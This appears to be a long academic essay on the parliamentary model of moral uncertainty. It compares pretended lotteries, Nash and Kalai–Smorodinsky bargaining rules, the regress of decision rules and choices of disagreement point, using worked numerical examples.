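A real lottery will sometimes select an option that almost everyone rejects. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord adopt Bostrom's pretended lottery, in which members believe a lottery will decide but the option with the most votes always wins. They accept that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time, but say that in a moral parliament "we are free to stipulate their ignorance". They suggest similar stipulations could deal with other problems of voting systems, such as the incentive to misreport preferences.

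If the 60/40 parliament works this way, the egoists' motion for plurality rule passes the first time, so they don't need to call repeated votes. In the ballot between the two permanent rules, the delegates expect scores of 0.6 and 0.4, but the real result is 1 and 0.

The delegates may still all vote for the charter, in which case it wins and both sides get what they were promised. But the egoists accepted 0.8 only because they thought refusing was worth 0.6, when it was really worth 1. The utilitarians' share depends entirely on this mistake. If the egoists found out, they would have no reason to make another such deal, and they could repeal the charter unless its terms prevented that.

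The false belief can also hurt the utilitarians. Suppose the egoists offer a charter that lets them decide about time and half of the money. The charter is worth 0.9 to the egoists and 0.35 to the utilitarians, who refuse because they think they can expect 0.4 from the lottery. The parliament then votes, the egoists win, and the utilitarians get nothing.

The larger side can also lose. Suppose the egoists split their 60 votes equally among three slightly different plans for permanent egoist rule. They see little reason to unite, because they believe the three plans have a combined 60 percent chance of winning anyway. In fact, the utilitarian plan wins with 40 votes to 20 for each of the others. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a commenter suggested fixing such problems with an elimination run-off, in which the delegates forget each round and always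 believe that the current one is the only vote on the issue. The commenter suspected that this would have its own disadvantages.

### Can delegates debate a rule they are wrong about?

A debate can be coherent even if every speaker is mistaken about the current voting rule. Real voters often misunderstand their electoral systems and argue about them anyway. Delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so the agent can give them whatever beliefs are useful. If the motion is about dinner, a false belief about how votes are counted does no obvious harm and may lead to a better compromise.

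A motion to adopt plurality rule is different, because the parliament already picks the option with the most votes. Passing it can therefore change only what the delegates believe. If they learn that plurality rule is now in force, the egoists know they will win every vote and stop bargaining. If the agent keeps them believing in the lottery even after they have voted to abolish it, their vote has had no effect, and the parliament can't really amend its voting rule.

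The delegates might also work out from past results that the lottery isn't real. Each time the larger side wins a 60/40 vote, a delegate has a little more reason to doubt the lottery, which would produce that result only 60 percent of the time. A delegate who started out 99 percent sure that the lottery was real would be only about 50 percent sure after nine such votes in a row. Unanimous votes provide no evidence either way, so the pretence could last a long time in a parliament that always reached a compromise, but contested votes on the rules would expose it.

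Amnesia would prevent the delegates from learning this way, but it would interfere with bargaining, because trading a vote today for a vote next month requires someone to remember the trade. The commenter who proposed amnesia recognised this and thought that delegates might have to remember some binding agreements. They would then need to remember their promises while forgetting the results of the votes those promises were about.

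Even if the agent managed all this, there would be little reason to trust the outcome of a debate about the rules. Such a vote is meant to show which rule each theory would prefer, but delegates who are wrong about the present rule compare every proposal with the wrong alternative. The utilitarians' rejection of 0.35 therefore shows nothing about what utilitarianism recommends in the agent's actual situation. The pretended lottery is a reasonable device for decisions about dinner or donations, but the agent can't use it to decide whether to keep it.

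### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to ban motions about the voting rule. This may be enough for a person. Newberry and Ord want common sense to determine which motions the parliament considers, so Kira can decline to put the voting rule on the agenda, and her delegates cannot force a vote.

If delegates can propose motions, a ban has loopholes like those in a rule against expelling theories from a successor. The egoists could propose putting all the agent's money into a trust that pays only for the agent's own comfort. This is an ordinary spending decision, but it is irreversible and has a 60 percent chance of passing each time. Banning everything irreversible would go too far, since it would rule out having children. Limiting how often delegates can repeat a motion only slows the process. If the egoists get one attempt every ten years, the chance that the lottery survives five attempts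 is still 1 percent.

Any new rule could also take effect after a delay, so that delegates don't know whom it will benefit. If the delegates share the agent's expectations about future credences, and these expectations are consistent, egoism's expected credence at any later date is still 60 percent. If we also count only what happens after the new rule takes effect, and the credences stop changing then, the lottery is worth 0.6 to the egoists, and plurality rule is worth the probability that egoism will be ahead on that date.

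If egoism's credence is equally likely to be 65 or 55 percent by then, egoism is certain to be ahead, and the egoists support the motion as strongly as before. If its credence is equally likely to be 75 or 45 percent, plurality rule is worth 0.5 to each side. The egoists vote against it because proportional chances are worth 0.6 to them, and the utilitarians vote for it because proportional chances are worth only 0.4 to them. If the agent will have become certain of one theory or the other, egoism has a 60 percent chance of being ahead, and neither side cares which rule applies. A delay can therefore remove the egoists' motive, but in some cases it gives the utilitarians one. It also doesn't stop a motion that names its beneficiary, such as "egoism decides everything from 2040".

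The delay does give opponents time to respond. If the utilitarians can hold one repeal vote before a new rule takes effect, they have a 40 percent chance of stopping it. Each attempt by the egoists then has a 36 percent chance of succeeding (0.6 × 0.6), and the lottery's chance of surviving five attempts rises from 1 percent to 11 percent.

Newberry and Ord considered and rejected a more radical fix, a single session for the agent's whole life. They note that it would avoid having to decide, somewhat arbitrarily, when to convene. It would also prevent the bad sequences described above, because nobody could call the same vote again, and the egoists and utilitarians could trade influence over time for influence over money in the same negotiation. A commenter in the *Polymath* discussion made a similar suggestion, that the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise and agree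 on a policy for all possible decisions.

But if the negotiations failed, a real lottery would settle the agent's whole life in one draw. The session would also fix each theory's influence according to the agent's credences on that day. Someone who held it at 20, with 60 percent credence in egoism, would still be living by the result at 40, even if she was then 95 percent sure of utilitarianism. The delegates could avoid this by agreeing that each theory's influence should change with the agent's credence in it, and both sides might welcome this if each expected new arguments to favour its own theory. But they would then have to work out in advance what the agent should do in every situation under every possible set of credences, and Newberry and Ord consider this task intractable even for a single set.

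## A Nash-bargaining parliament chooses its bargaining rule

In the last example, 60 egoists and 40 utilitarians preferred several charters to a lottery, and the voting rule didn't determine which one they would sign. The Nash bargaining solution, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use instead of a vote, selects one agreement. It also lets us calculate what the delegates would do if they had to bargain over the formula itself.

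### How the formula works

A theory's gain from an option is how much better the option is than the disagreement point, on that theory's own scale. To assess an option, one raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence and multiplies the results. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, scores u₁ and u₂, and disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the product is

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

The parliament chooses the option with the largest product, ignoring any option that some theory ranks below the disagreement point.

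The simplest charter, with the egoists in charge of time and the utilitarians in charge of money, was worth 0.8 to the egoists and 0.7 to the utilitarians. If the disagreement point is the lottery, worth 0.6 and 0.4, the gains are 0.2 and 0.3 and the product is 0.2^0.6 × 0.3^0.4, or about 0.235. If the egoists also took a fifth of the money, the gains would be 0.24 and 0.16 and the product about 0.204. No other division of time and money beats 0.235, so the delegates sign the simple charter. (This is a new calculation, as are the other results below that have no named source.)

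The formula doesn't need an exchange rate between theories. Doubling every utilitarian score doubles the utilitarian gain from every charter, which multiplies all the products by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Adding ten to every utilitarian score leaves the gains unchanged, because the utilitarian score at the disagreement point also rises by ten.

The result also stays the same if the agent counts one theory as two. Replacing utilitarianism with two identical copies, at 25 and 15 percent, leaves every product unchanged, because 0.3^0.4 equals 0.3^0.25 × 0.3^0.15. Under "my favourite theory", the same split could change which theory is the favourite. The result is certain to stay the same only if the copies are identical, but slightly different versions of a theory would usually change it only slightly.

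The formula requires every theory to rank gambles by their average score. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that some theories don't, such as one that judges every gamble by its worst possible result, and they don't know how to include such theories. They also count lotteries between options as options.

With only two options, the strength of each theory's preference makes no difference. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if two theories prefer different options, and the disagreement point gives each theory the score of the option it likes less, the parliament chooses a lottery in which each theory's favourite has a probability equal to the credence in that theory. A parliament split 60/40 therefore chooses a 60/40 lottery, as it would under proportional chances voting without a deal.

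A good compromise option changes this. In their example, option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option C scores 0 and 1, and option B scores 0.7 on both, with a disagreement point of 0 for both theories. With equal credences, the product is 0.7 for B, 0.5 for a coin toss between A and C, and 0 for A or C alone. B wins whenever the credence in the first theory is between 30 and 70 percent.

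Averaging the same numbers also selects B in that range. The two methods differ above 70 percent, where averaging switches to A and gives the second theory a score of zero. At 80 percent, the Nash formula selects a lottery with a one in three chance of A and a two in three chance of B, which gives the second theory an expected score of 0.47.

### One decision at a time

One of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objections concerns how the agent groups decisions together. Jenny can kill one person or let two die. She can also give a million dollars to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence evenly between total utilitarianism, on which the choice about the money matters much more than the choice about killing, and common-sense morality, on which the reverse is true. Each cell of the table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense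 score second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions separately, each has two options on which the theories disagree, so under the formula she should toss a fair coin for each. Her expected score is then 0 on both theories. If she treats them as a single decision with four options, under the formula she should let the two people die and fund work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. The combined decision scores higher because each theory can concede the issue that matters less to it in exchange for the one that matters more, a trade that separate bargains don't allow.

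Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call these the small-world and grand-world versions of the problem. In principle, the right version would include every decision Jenny will ever make, but nobody can work that out, and any smaller grouping is arbitrary. Averaging avoids this difficulty if the theories treat the issues as separable. Under averaging, with the numbers in the table as a common scale, Jenny should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, whether she makes the decisions together or separately.

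The philosopher Michael Plant (2022, *Wheeling and dealing*) doesn't think this is a strong objection. He imagines a student with 40 percent credence in a theory that prioritises existential risk and 60 percent in one that prioritises poverty. If the two sides decided on a career and on donations separately, they would split each one, but someone who divides a career between AI safety research and international development is unlikely to do well in either. If they negotiate over both choices together, they might agree on one career and send most of the donations to the other cause. Plant says that planning a life is complicated even for people without moral doubts, and that this complexity is no reason to use simpler rules.

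That is a fair reply to the complaint that grand-world bargaining is hard. It answers the complaint about arbitrariness less well, because the student still needs to know which decisions to bundle, and the formula's result depends on the bundle. This matters a great deal for a parliament that may change its own rules, since a new rule will apply to decisions that no one has listed yet.

### Aversion to moral risk

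The other objection is about risk. Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Logarithms fall steeply as a gain approaches zero, so options that leave any theory with very little score poorly.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two acts, two equally likely states of the world and two equally credible theories. The first act scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in one state, and the reverse in the other. The second act scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. If the theories share a scale, both acts average 1.5, so averaging ranks them equally. The Nash formula averages each theory's scores over the states before combining the theories. The gains are then 1.5 and 1.5 for the first act and 2 and 1 for the second, so the formula ranks the first act higher, at 1.5 to about 1.41.

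At first this looks like an advantage, because it can explain why people divide their donations. Suppose James has a fixed sum to donate and is unsure whether reducing poverty or helping animals does more good. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, then under averaging James should give everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Under the Nash formula, with the disagreement point at each theory's worst result, he should divide the money in proportion to his credence in each theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that philanthropists already use something like this to distribute billions of dollars.

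However, the formula ranks a weighted coin toss that sends the whole sum to one cause equally with the split, because both give each theory the same expected score and the formula uses nothing else. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin. One could reply that if many donors tossed coins, the total would be divided anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this reply mixes the question of how to coordinate many donors with that of how one person should handle moral doubt.

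In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared the formula with a version of averaging that rescales theories so that each one's scores have the same spread. They counted the problem of small worlds and the attitude to risk against the formula. It was somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, but they weren't sure whether this was an advantage. They tentatively concluded that the formula was inferior to averaging, and reached the same conclusion in their abstract for a 2023 working paper. But in the article published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they called it "an open question" which approach was better.

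### Why a Nash parliament keeps the Nash rule

If the experts can't decide between the two methods, an agent might ask the delegates. Suppose the delegates already use the Nash rule and have to choose between keeping it and adopting another. They care about a rule only for the outcome it produces, so they are in effect choosing between the two rules' outcomes.

John Nash showed in 1950 that only one bargaining rule satisfies four conditions. The rule must never select an outcome if another is better for one player and no worse for the others, and its choice must not depend on the units or zero points of anyone's scale. Players in identical positions must get identical results. Finally, if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice must stay the same, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The weighted version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt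 use drops the equal-treatment condition, since credences differ, and keeps the other three.

Delegates who use the Nash rule to choose a bargaining rule will keep it against any rival, because it satisfies independence. The Nash outcome has the largest product of all the original options. A ballot on rules offers only a few of those options, such as the Nash outcome, the outcome of a rival rule and lotteries between them. The Nash outcome still has the largest product in this smaller set, so the delegates choose it again.

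This argument assumes that the disagreement point stays fixed. A case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows what can happen if it moves. Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether all sentient creatures or only humans have moral status. He has four applications.

| Application | Score if all sentient creatures count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
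| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine research is worse than disease eradication on both theories, so its presence shouldn't affect Abdullah's decision, but it can. Suppose his credences are equal and the disagreement point consists of each theory's lowest score among the applications. Without the migraine research, the disagreement point is (10, 0) and the formula selects disease eradication. With the migraine research, it is (−50, 0) and the formula selects cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the disagreement point only from options on the Pareto frontier, which would exclude the migraine research. An option is on the frontier if no alternative is better on one theory without being worse on another.

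Their suggestion solves Abdullah's problem but doesn't protect the Nash rule in a vote on rules. When two theories disagree about which of two rules is better, both rules' outcomes are on the frontier of the choice between them. If the parliament recalculates the disagreement point from those two outcomes, a Nash parliament with equal credences tosses a coin between its own rule and the rival. For the Nash rule to select itself, the delegates must therefore keep the disagreement point of the original problem.

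### Why a Kalai–Smorodinsky parliament might not

Not everyone accepts independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the suggestion that the best result a player could hope for should affect the bargain, even if the players don't choose that result. A player who could have gained a lot may reasonably expect more than one who could only have gained a little. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this point has about as much merit for moral theories as for people.

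Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky built this idea into a rival rule in 1975. Their rule gives each player the same fraction of that player's largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. It replaces independence with a condition called monotonicity. Roughly, if new options raise the best result available to one player at every level of gain for the other, the first player must not end up worse off. As it stands, the rule ignores credences, so the examples below use two theories with 50 percent credence each.

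Suppose utilitarian and Kantian delegates are choosing a plan for the agent's year. The utilitarians' favourite plan scores 1 on their theory and 0 on the Kantian one, and the Kantians' favourite scores the reverse. A compromise plan scores 0.6 for the utilitarians and 0.8 for the Kantians. The disagreement point is 0 for both. The delegates can use lotteries, so the Pareto frontier consists of two line segments, from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) and from there to (1, 0).

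With equal credences, the Nash rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two scores. This is the compromise, (0.6, 0.8), because its product is 0.48 and the product falls in both directions along the frontier. Each side could gain at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both the same score. The highest equal score on the frontier is two thirds, which the parliament reaches with a lottery giving a five in six chance of the compromise and a one in six chance of the utilitarians' favourite plan.

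Adding a fourth plan that scores 1 for the utilitarians and 0.7 for the Kantians shows why someone might prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. For any given utilitarian score, the Kantians can now do at least as well as before. But their score drops from 0.8 to 0.7 under the Nash rule, because the new plan has the largest product, while it rises from 0.67 to 0.77 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

The delegates now choose between the two rules, with the fourth plan removed and the disagreement point still at (0, 0). The utilitarians prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, which gives them 0.67 instead of 0.6. The Kantians prefer the Nash outcome, which gives them 0.8 instead of 0.67. If the parliament currently uses the Nash rule, it picks the Nash outcome, as independence guarantees.

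If the parliament currently uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it recalculates the most each side can gain in this smaller choice, which is two thirds for the utilitarians and 0.8 for the Kantians. It then chooses the outcome that gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum. That outcome is (0.625, 0.75), or 93.75 percent of each maximum, and the parliament reaches it through a lottery with a five in eight chance of adopting the Nash rule and a three in eight chance of keeping its own.

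These figures are new calculations, not results from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who leave rival bargaining rules outside their paper's scope. They don't show that a Kalai–Smorodinsky parliament would always vote this way. In the example where the compromise scored 0.7 on both theories, the two rules produce the same outcome when credences are equal, so the delegates would have no reason to prefer either rule.

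### When a Nash parliament would switch

Jenny's case shows a limit to the Nash rule's stability. Suppose her parliament knows it will face both of her decisions in turn and must first choose a rule for them. One motion is to apply the Nash rule to each decision separately. A rival motion is to average the theories' scores for each decision separately, using the table's numbers as a common scale. The disagreement point for the vote is −10 on both theories, the lowest score of any option on the frontier.

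The separate Nash decisions produce two coin tosses, with an expected score of 0 on both theories. Averaging scores 9 on both. All the delegates therefore prefer averaging, so a parliament that uses the Nash rule to choose between the motions adopts averaging unanimously.

This is consistent with the independence argument, which applies when the Nash rule's outcome is the best of all possible results by the Nash standard. A series of small Nash bargains need not produce that outcome. A third motion, to apply the Nash rule to both decisions at once, would do as well as averaging. So a Nash parliament will keep its rule if it can bargain over everything the rule will govern, but it may have good reason to give the rule up if it must decide one issue at a time.

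### Whether self-selection justifies a rule

Self-selection is weak evidence for the Nash rule, even though a parliament that used a rule to vote that same rule out would seem to be using the wrong one. Rules with nothing else to recommend them can easily select themselves. For example, if utilitarianism decides everything, including which rule the parliament should use, it will choose the rule under which it decides everything. Semih Koray has proved that, under certain conditions, dictatorships are the only voting rules using only rankings that always select themselves.

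One rule can also pass the test while another that produces the same outcome fails it. Suppose the utilitarian and Kantian scores share a scale, and the parliament maximises the score of whichever theory does worse. In the example of the agent's year, this rule gives (2/3, 2/3), the same outcome as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. A parliament using it would choose it over the Nash rule, since the worse-off theory gets 0.67 instead of 0.6. A Kalai–Smorodinsky parliament would not reliably choose its own rule over the Nash rule. Self-selection therefore depends on how a rule responds to a shorter list of options, not on whether its outcomes are fair.

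Failing the test is more informative, because a failure makes the parliament's decision depend on how many times the delegates question the procedure. Suppose they choose a rule for choosing the plan, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on. At each level, the options are the two outcomes from the row above. The utilitarian score comes first.

| Question before the parliament | Outcome under the Nash rule | Outcome under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule |
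|---|---|---|
| Which plan? | 0.600, 0.800 | 0.667, 0.667 |
| Which rule should choose the plan? | 0.600, 0.800 | 0.625, 0.750 |
| Which rule should choose that rule? | 0.600, 0.800 | 0.610, 0.780 |
| Which rule should make that choice? | 0.600, 0.800 | 0.604, 0.792 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky parliament gets closer to the Nash outcome at every level because the Nash rule always gives the same answer, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule always gives a compromise between the two. This is not evidence that the Nash rule is better, since the process favors inflexible rules whether they are good or bad. If utilitarian dictatorship replaces the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky parliament moves from (0.67, 0.67) to (0.75, 0.5), then to (0.8, 0.4), and eventually towards (1, 0).

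### The regress of rules

The table shows a simple case of the regress mentioned earlier, in which an agent who is unsure about morality is also unsure about every rule for handling that uncertainty.

Philip Trammell proposes looking for a fixed point, a value for each option that the rules' results approach at higher levels. Suppose two equally credible theories give an option scores of 12 and 0. At every level, the agent is evenly split between plain averaging and a cautious rule that gives the lower score twice as much weight. At the first level, averaging gives the option 6 and the cautious rule gives it 4. Applying both rules to those results gives 5 and 4.67, and applying them again gives 4.83 and 4.78. The values approach 4.8, which the agent could use to reach a decision while remaining unsure which rule is right.

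In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney objects that this works only under strong assumptions. At each level, the agent must give credence to only finitely many rules, and every rule must score all the options on a shared scale. Each rule must also compromise, so when the level below gives an option several different scores, the new score must fall strictly between the highest and the lowest. "My favourite theory" doesn't compromise, because it uses only one theory's score, and "my favourite option" doesn't seem to produce suitable scores. Tarsney also thinks that an ideal reasoner should probably give some credence to infinitely many rules, which can prevent the scores from converging.

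In the parliament, the Nash rule also fails the compromise condition, because its outcome stays at (0.6, 0.8). The values in the table converge only because the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's outcome moves toward that point. If the agent were undecided between the Nash rule and utilitarian dictatorship, the two outcomes would be (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) at every level, and the regress would never converge.

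Another response is to stop worrying about it. Andrew Sepielli distinguishes conscious doubts from those that remain in the background. Kira might have background doubts about a bargaining rule but use it without thinking about the alternatives. But Sepielli concedes that this only explains how people manage to act. It doesn't show that ignoring the alternatives is reasonable.

Tarsney argues that the regress has to end with a rule that applies to agents whether or not they believe in it. Someone with unlimited reasoning power but no special insight into which principles are correct would probably have some doubt about the rules at every level. If no rule could apply until they had dealt with their doubts about it, they could never act rationally, which Tarsney finds unacceptable.

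Tarsney also has an argument that doesn't involve a regress. Suppose a requirement of rationality applied to people only if they thought it more likely than not that it did. Someone with 47 percent credence that the requirement applied to them could then be certain that it didn't. Nobody could be wrong about what rationality required of them, because their beliefs about it would make it so. A bargaining rule that was correct only because the delegates chose it under that same rule would have a similar defect.

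One possible rule that applies whatever an agent believes is to follow the true moral theory, even when the agent has good reason to think it false. Tarsney rejects this rule using a case from Abelard Podgorski. An agent has equal credence in two theories and can choose a safe option that scores 0 on both or a risky option with two equally likely outcomes. The first outcome scores 1 on the first theory and −2 on the second, while the second outcome scores −2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. The risky option therefore averages −0.5 on each theory, so the safe option ranks higher on both. But suppose the agent knows that the first outcome will occur if and only if the first theory is true. The risky option is then certain to score 1 on the true theory, so following that theory means choosing the safe option even though the agent knows it is worse.

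The Nash formula can lead to the same bad choice. If both groups of delegates use the agent's ordinary probabilities, each expects −0.5 from the risky option, and they unanimously choose the safe one. They choose correctly only if each group calculates the probabilities assuming its own theory is true. Averaging over every combination of theory and outcome gives the right answer without this adjustment, because the combinations with a score of −2 have zero probability.

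Tarsney's own proposal for stopping the regress is the enkratic principle, which says that people should respond appropriately to their beliefs about what they have reason to do. It stops the regress because it takes account of people's doubts about morality but not their doubts about the principle itself. Tarsney uses maximising expected choiceworthiness as the working version, but says that a principle allowing other attitudes to risk would serve the argument almost as well.

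On this view, a parliament's vote on its bargaining rule can't determine how its agent ought to handle moral uncertainty. Whether the correct response is averaging or the Nash rule, it remains correct even if every delegate prefers the other. Tarsney's argument doesn't show which one is correct, so the choice has to depend on considerations such as Jenny's two decisions and the attitude to risk.

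Plant tentatively prefers bargaining to averaging but isn't sure whether it helps with the regress. In a table comparing the approaches, Plant credits averaging with avoiding the regress, says that "my favourite theory" does not, and puts a question mark next to bargaining. Each delegate is by definition certain of a moral theory, so it makes no sense to ask what delegates should do if they doubt it. But the agent they represent may still divide credence between bargaining, averaging and other methods.

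One could try to represent those doubts by giving seats to the methods as well as to the moral theories. Some delegates would speak for averaging and others for the Nash rule, in proportion to the agent's credence in each. But the delegates for the methods would need scores for the options before they could bargain, and the parliament would still need a bargaining rule to reach an agreement. If it used the Nash rule, the agent would be relying on that rule to settle their doubts about it.

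## How the disagreement point decides which theories keep influence

A Nash-bargaining parliament votes to keep its formula as long as the disagreement point stays the same. But the delegates may want to move the disagreement point, and moving it can change a theory's influence as much as a large change in credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the disagreement point matters because no party accepts an option it ranks below that point, and because a party that would gain little from a deal can hold out for better terms than one that badly needs the deal.

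When people bargain, the facts of their situation usually determine the disagreement point. If a union and an employer can't agree on pay, the workers may strike, and both sides can estimate what that would cost them. When the negotiation is a metaphorical one between moral theories, no such facts exist, so the modeller has to choose a point. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the disagreement point a free variable in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's theory.

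The same difficulty arises in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023). The agents in its model live in distant parts of the universe and cannot communicate. Each has a reason to take the others' values into account, because its own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. They need a compromise, but since they don't negotiate, it's unclear what would count as failing to reach one.

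*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), by contrast, does not treat specifying a disagreement point as a significant assumption. One can stipulate each party's score at the disagreement point, or how far each option improves on that score. Either is enough for the formula to work, but different stipulations can produce very different results.

### Candidate disagreement points

The anti-utopia point gives every theory the worst result available to it. There may be no single option that produces all these results, since the worst option for one theory is often the best for another. As Abdullah's grant applications showed, the point can also depend on an option nobody would choose, unless we count only options on the Pareto frontier.

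The random dictator point is what each theory expects from a credence-weighted lottery over which theory decides. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* argued that a parliament with proportional chances voting must use this point, because its rules already determine what happens if nobody trades. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the point is undefined when a theory has several options tied for best. If Kira's No Pork delegates won the lottery, they wouldn't care whether she ate linguine or curry, but the other delegates would.

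*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) uses a similar lottery for ordinary bargaining. Each player has an equal chance of winning, but, roughly, the winner can't pick an option if another is just as good for the winner and better for the other player. This rule breaks ties between two theories, but it doesn't help Kira, because Vertebrate Welfare prefers linguine and Animal Welfare prefers curry.

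If the disagreement point is doing nothing, a theory that ranks doing nothing first can veto every alternative, even if you have little credence in it. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, you can save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man called George into its path. Suppose you have 99 percent credence in a theory that requires you to push him and 1 percent in one that forbids it. The second theory already ranks the disagreement point first, so no alternative is acceptable under it, and the formula selects not pushing.

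Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention using the option that is best on non-moral grounds as the disagreement point. For Kira, that would probably be the pork pie, which is best for her own welfare. Human Welfare would then have the same kind of veto.

Another commenter in the *Polymath* discussion suggested using ordinary conduct as the disagreement point. No theory would have to accept anything worse than a life of being kind to one's family, giving something to charity, telling white lies, cheating a little on one's taxes and not murdering anyone. This is easier to picture than a lottery between theories. But what is ordinary depends on the society, and in a slave-owning society this disagreement point would protect the theories that approve of slavery.

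Finally, the parliament could use whatever outcome its present rules would produce as its disagreement point. Under a real lottery, this is the random dictator point. Under plurality rule, it is the largest party's favourite option. If the delegates have already signed a charter, it is the outcome under that charter.

### One bargain, several starting points

An example from the *Polymath* discussion lets us compare these candidates. Bostrom's agent has 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in utilitarianism. Each plan scores *x* for egoism and *y* for utilitarianism, both between 0 and 1, and the agent can carry out any plan for which x² + y² is no more than 1. The Pareto frontier is the arc where x² + y² = 1. Starting from its favorite plan on this arc, a theory loses little by making a small concession. For example, raising the utilitarian score from 0 to 0.3 lowers the egoist score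 by less than 0.05.

If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the formula maximises x^0.9 × y^0.1. The maximum is at x² = 0.9 and y² = 0.1, so the egoists get 0.949 and the utilitarians 0.316. For any other disagreement point (d₁, d₂) that leaves both sides something to gain, the outcome is the point on the arc where

0.1 × x(x − d₁) = 0.9 × y(y − d₂)

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the square of each theory's score equals its credence, so we can measure the effect of other disagreement points in terms of credence. The last column of the table shows how much credence the utilitarians would need at (0, 0) to match their score from each of the other points.

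| Disagreement point | Exponents | Egoist score | Utilitarian score | Equivalent credence in utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), anti-utopia | Credences | 0.949 | 0.316 | 10% |
| (0.9, 0.1), random dictator | Equal | 0.957 | 0.289 | 8.4% |
| (0.9, 0.1), random dictator | Credences | 0.987 | 0.160 | 2.6% |
| (0.7, 0.3), ordinary conduct | Credences | 0.931 | 0.365 | 13% |
| (0, 0.5), doing nothing | Credences | 0.790 | 0.613 | 38% |
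| (1, 0), plurality rule in force | Either | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The scores for ordinary conduct and doing nothing are invented. Doing nothing might score (0, 0.5) if it gave the egoists no benefit but avoided half the harm that concerns the utilitarians.

A commenter in the discussion worked out two of these cases. For the random dictator point with equal exponents, the comment gives (0.95, 0.28), which is close to correct. For (0, 0) with exponents of nine and one, the correct answer is (0.949, 0.316), but the comment gives (0.98, 0.16). Those figures nearly match the third row of the table. The commenter therefore concluded that the random dictator point with equal exponents is better for the smaller theory, when in this example it is slightly worse.

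The utilitarians do so badly in the third row because their 10 percent credence counts against them twice, giving them both a poor disagreement point and a small exponent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model allows this combination, since they use credences as exponents and list the random dictator point as a possible disagreement point. Kaczmarek and colleagues count credence only once, because they use it to determine the disagreement point and give every theory the same exponent.

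But equal exponents make the result depend on how one counts theories. If utilitarianism is split into two identical theories with 5 percent credence each, the lottery stays the same, but the utilitarian gain appears twice in the product, which raises the utilitarian score from 0.289 to 0.336. To avoid this problem and still count credence only once, one can use credences as exponents and choose a disagreement point that doesn't depend on them.

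A simpler case shows how much the disagreement point affects which values survive. Suppose two theories are dividing a fixed sum of money, and each values its share in proportion to the amount. With credences as exponents, the Nash formula gives each theory its share at the disagreement point, plus a fraction of the remaining money equal to its credence. If the first theory gets 70 percent at the disagreement point and the second gets 10 percent, credence affects only how the other 20 percent is divided. Even with 90 percent credence, the second theory would get 10 + 18 = 28 percent of the money.

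A theory therefore keeps some influence unless the disagreement point gives it nothing and already gives the other side all it wants, which leaves no gains for both sides to share. The loss can be gradual. On the arc, if the utilitarians have 0 at the disagreement point and the egoists' score there rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the utilitarians' final score falls from 0.316 to 0.226, 0.102 and 0.

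The outcome depends on the balance between the two scores at the disagreement point, not just on how high they are. Starting from (0.6, 0.2) gives the same outcome as starting from (0, 0).

### When a 1 percent theory gets its way

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman called Heiyau who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But there are so many insects that averaging over her views leads her to spend almost all her time and money on them. Many people would call this fanatical. Whether the Nash formula avoids this result depends on the disagreement point.

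Suppose Heiyau has 1 percent credence in a view that gives priority to insects and 99 percent in one on which helping them is worthless. She can spend everything on insects, spend everything on ordinary good causes, or choose between the two by lottery. Each spending option scores 1 on the view that favours it and 0 on the other. Let the disagreement point be *A* units below 0 for the leading view and *B* units below 0 for the insect view.

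The rule for dividing money applies here too, with probability in place of money. The insect view starts at −B and receives 1 percent of the total available gain, which is 1 + A + B. Its option therefore wins with probability

0.01 × (1 + A + B) − B

If this comes to less than 0 or more than 1, one of the options wins outright. The table assumes that B is 0.

| How far disagreement falls below the leading view's worse option (A) | Chance that everything goes to insects |
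|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 or more | 100% |

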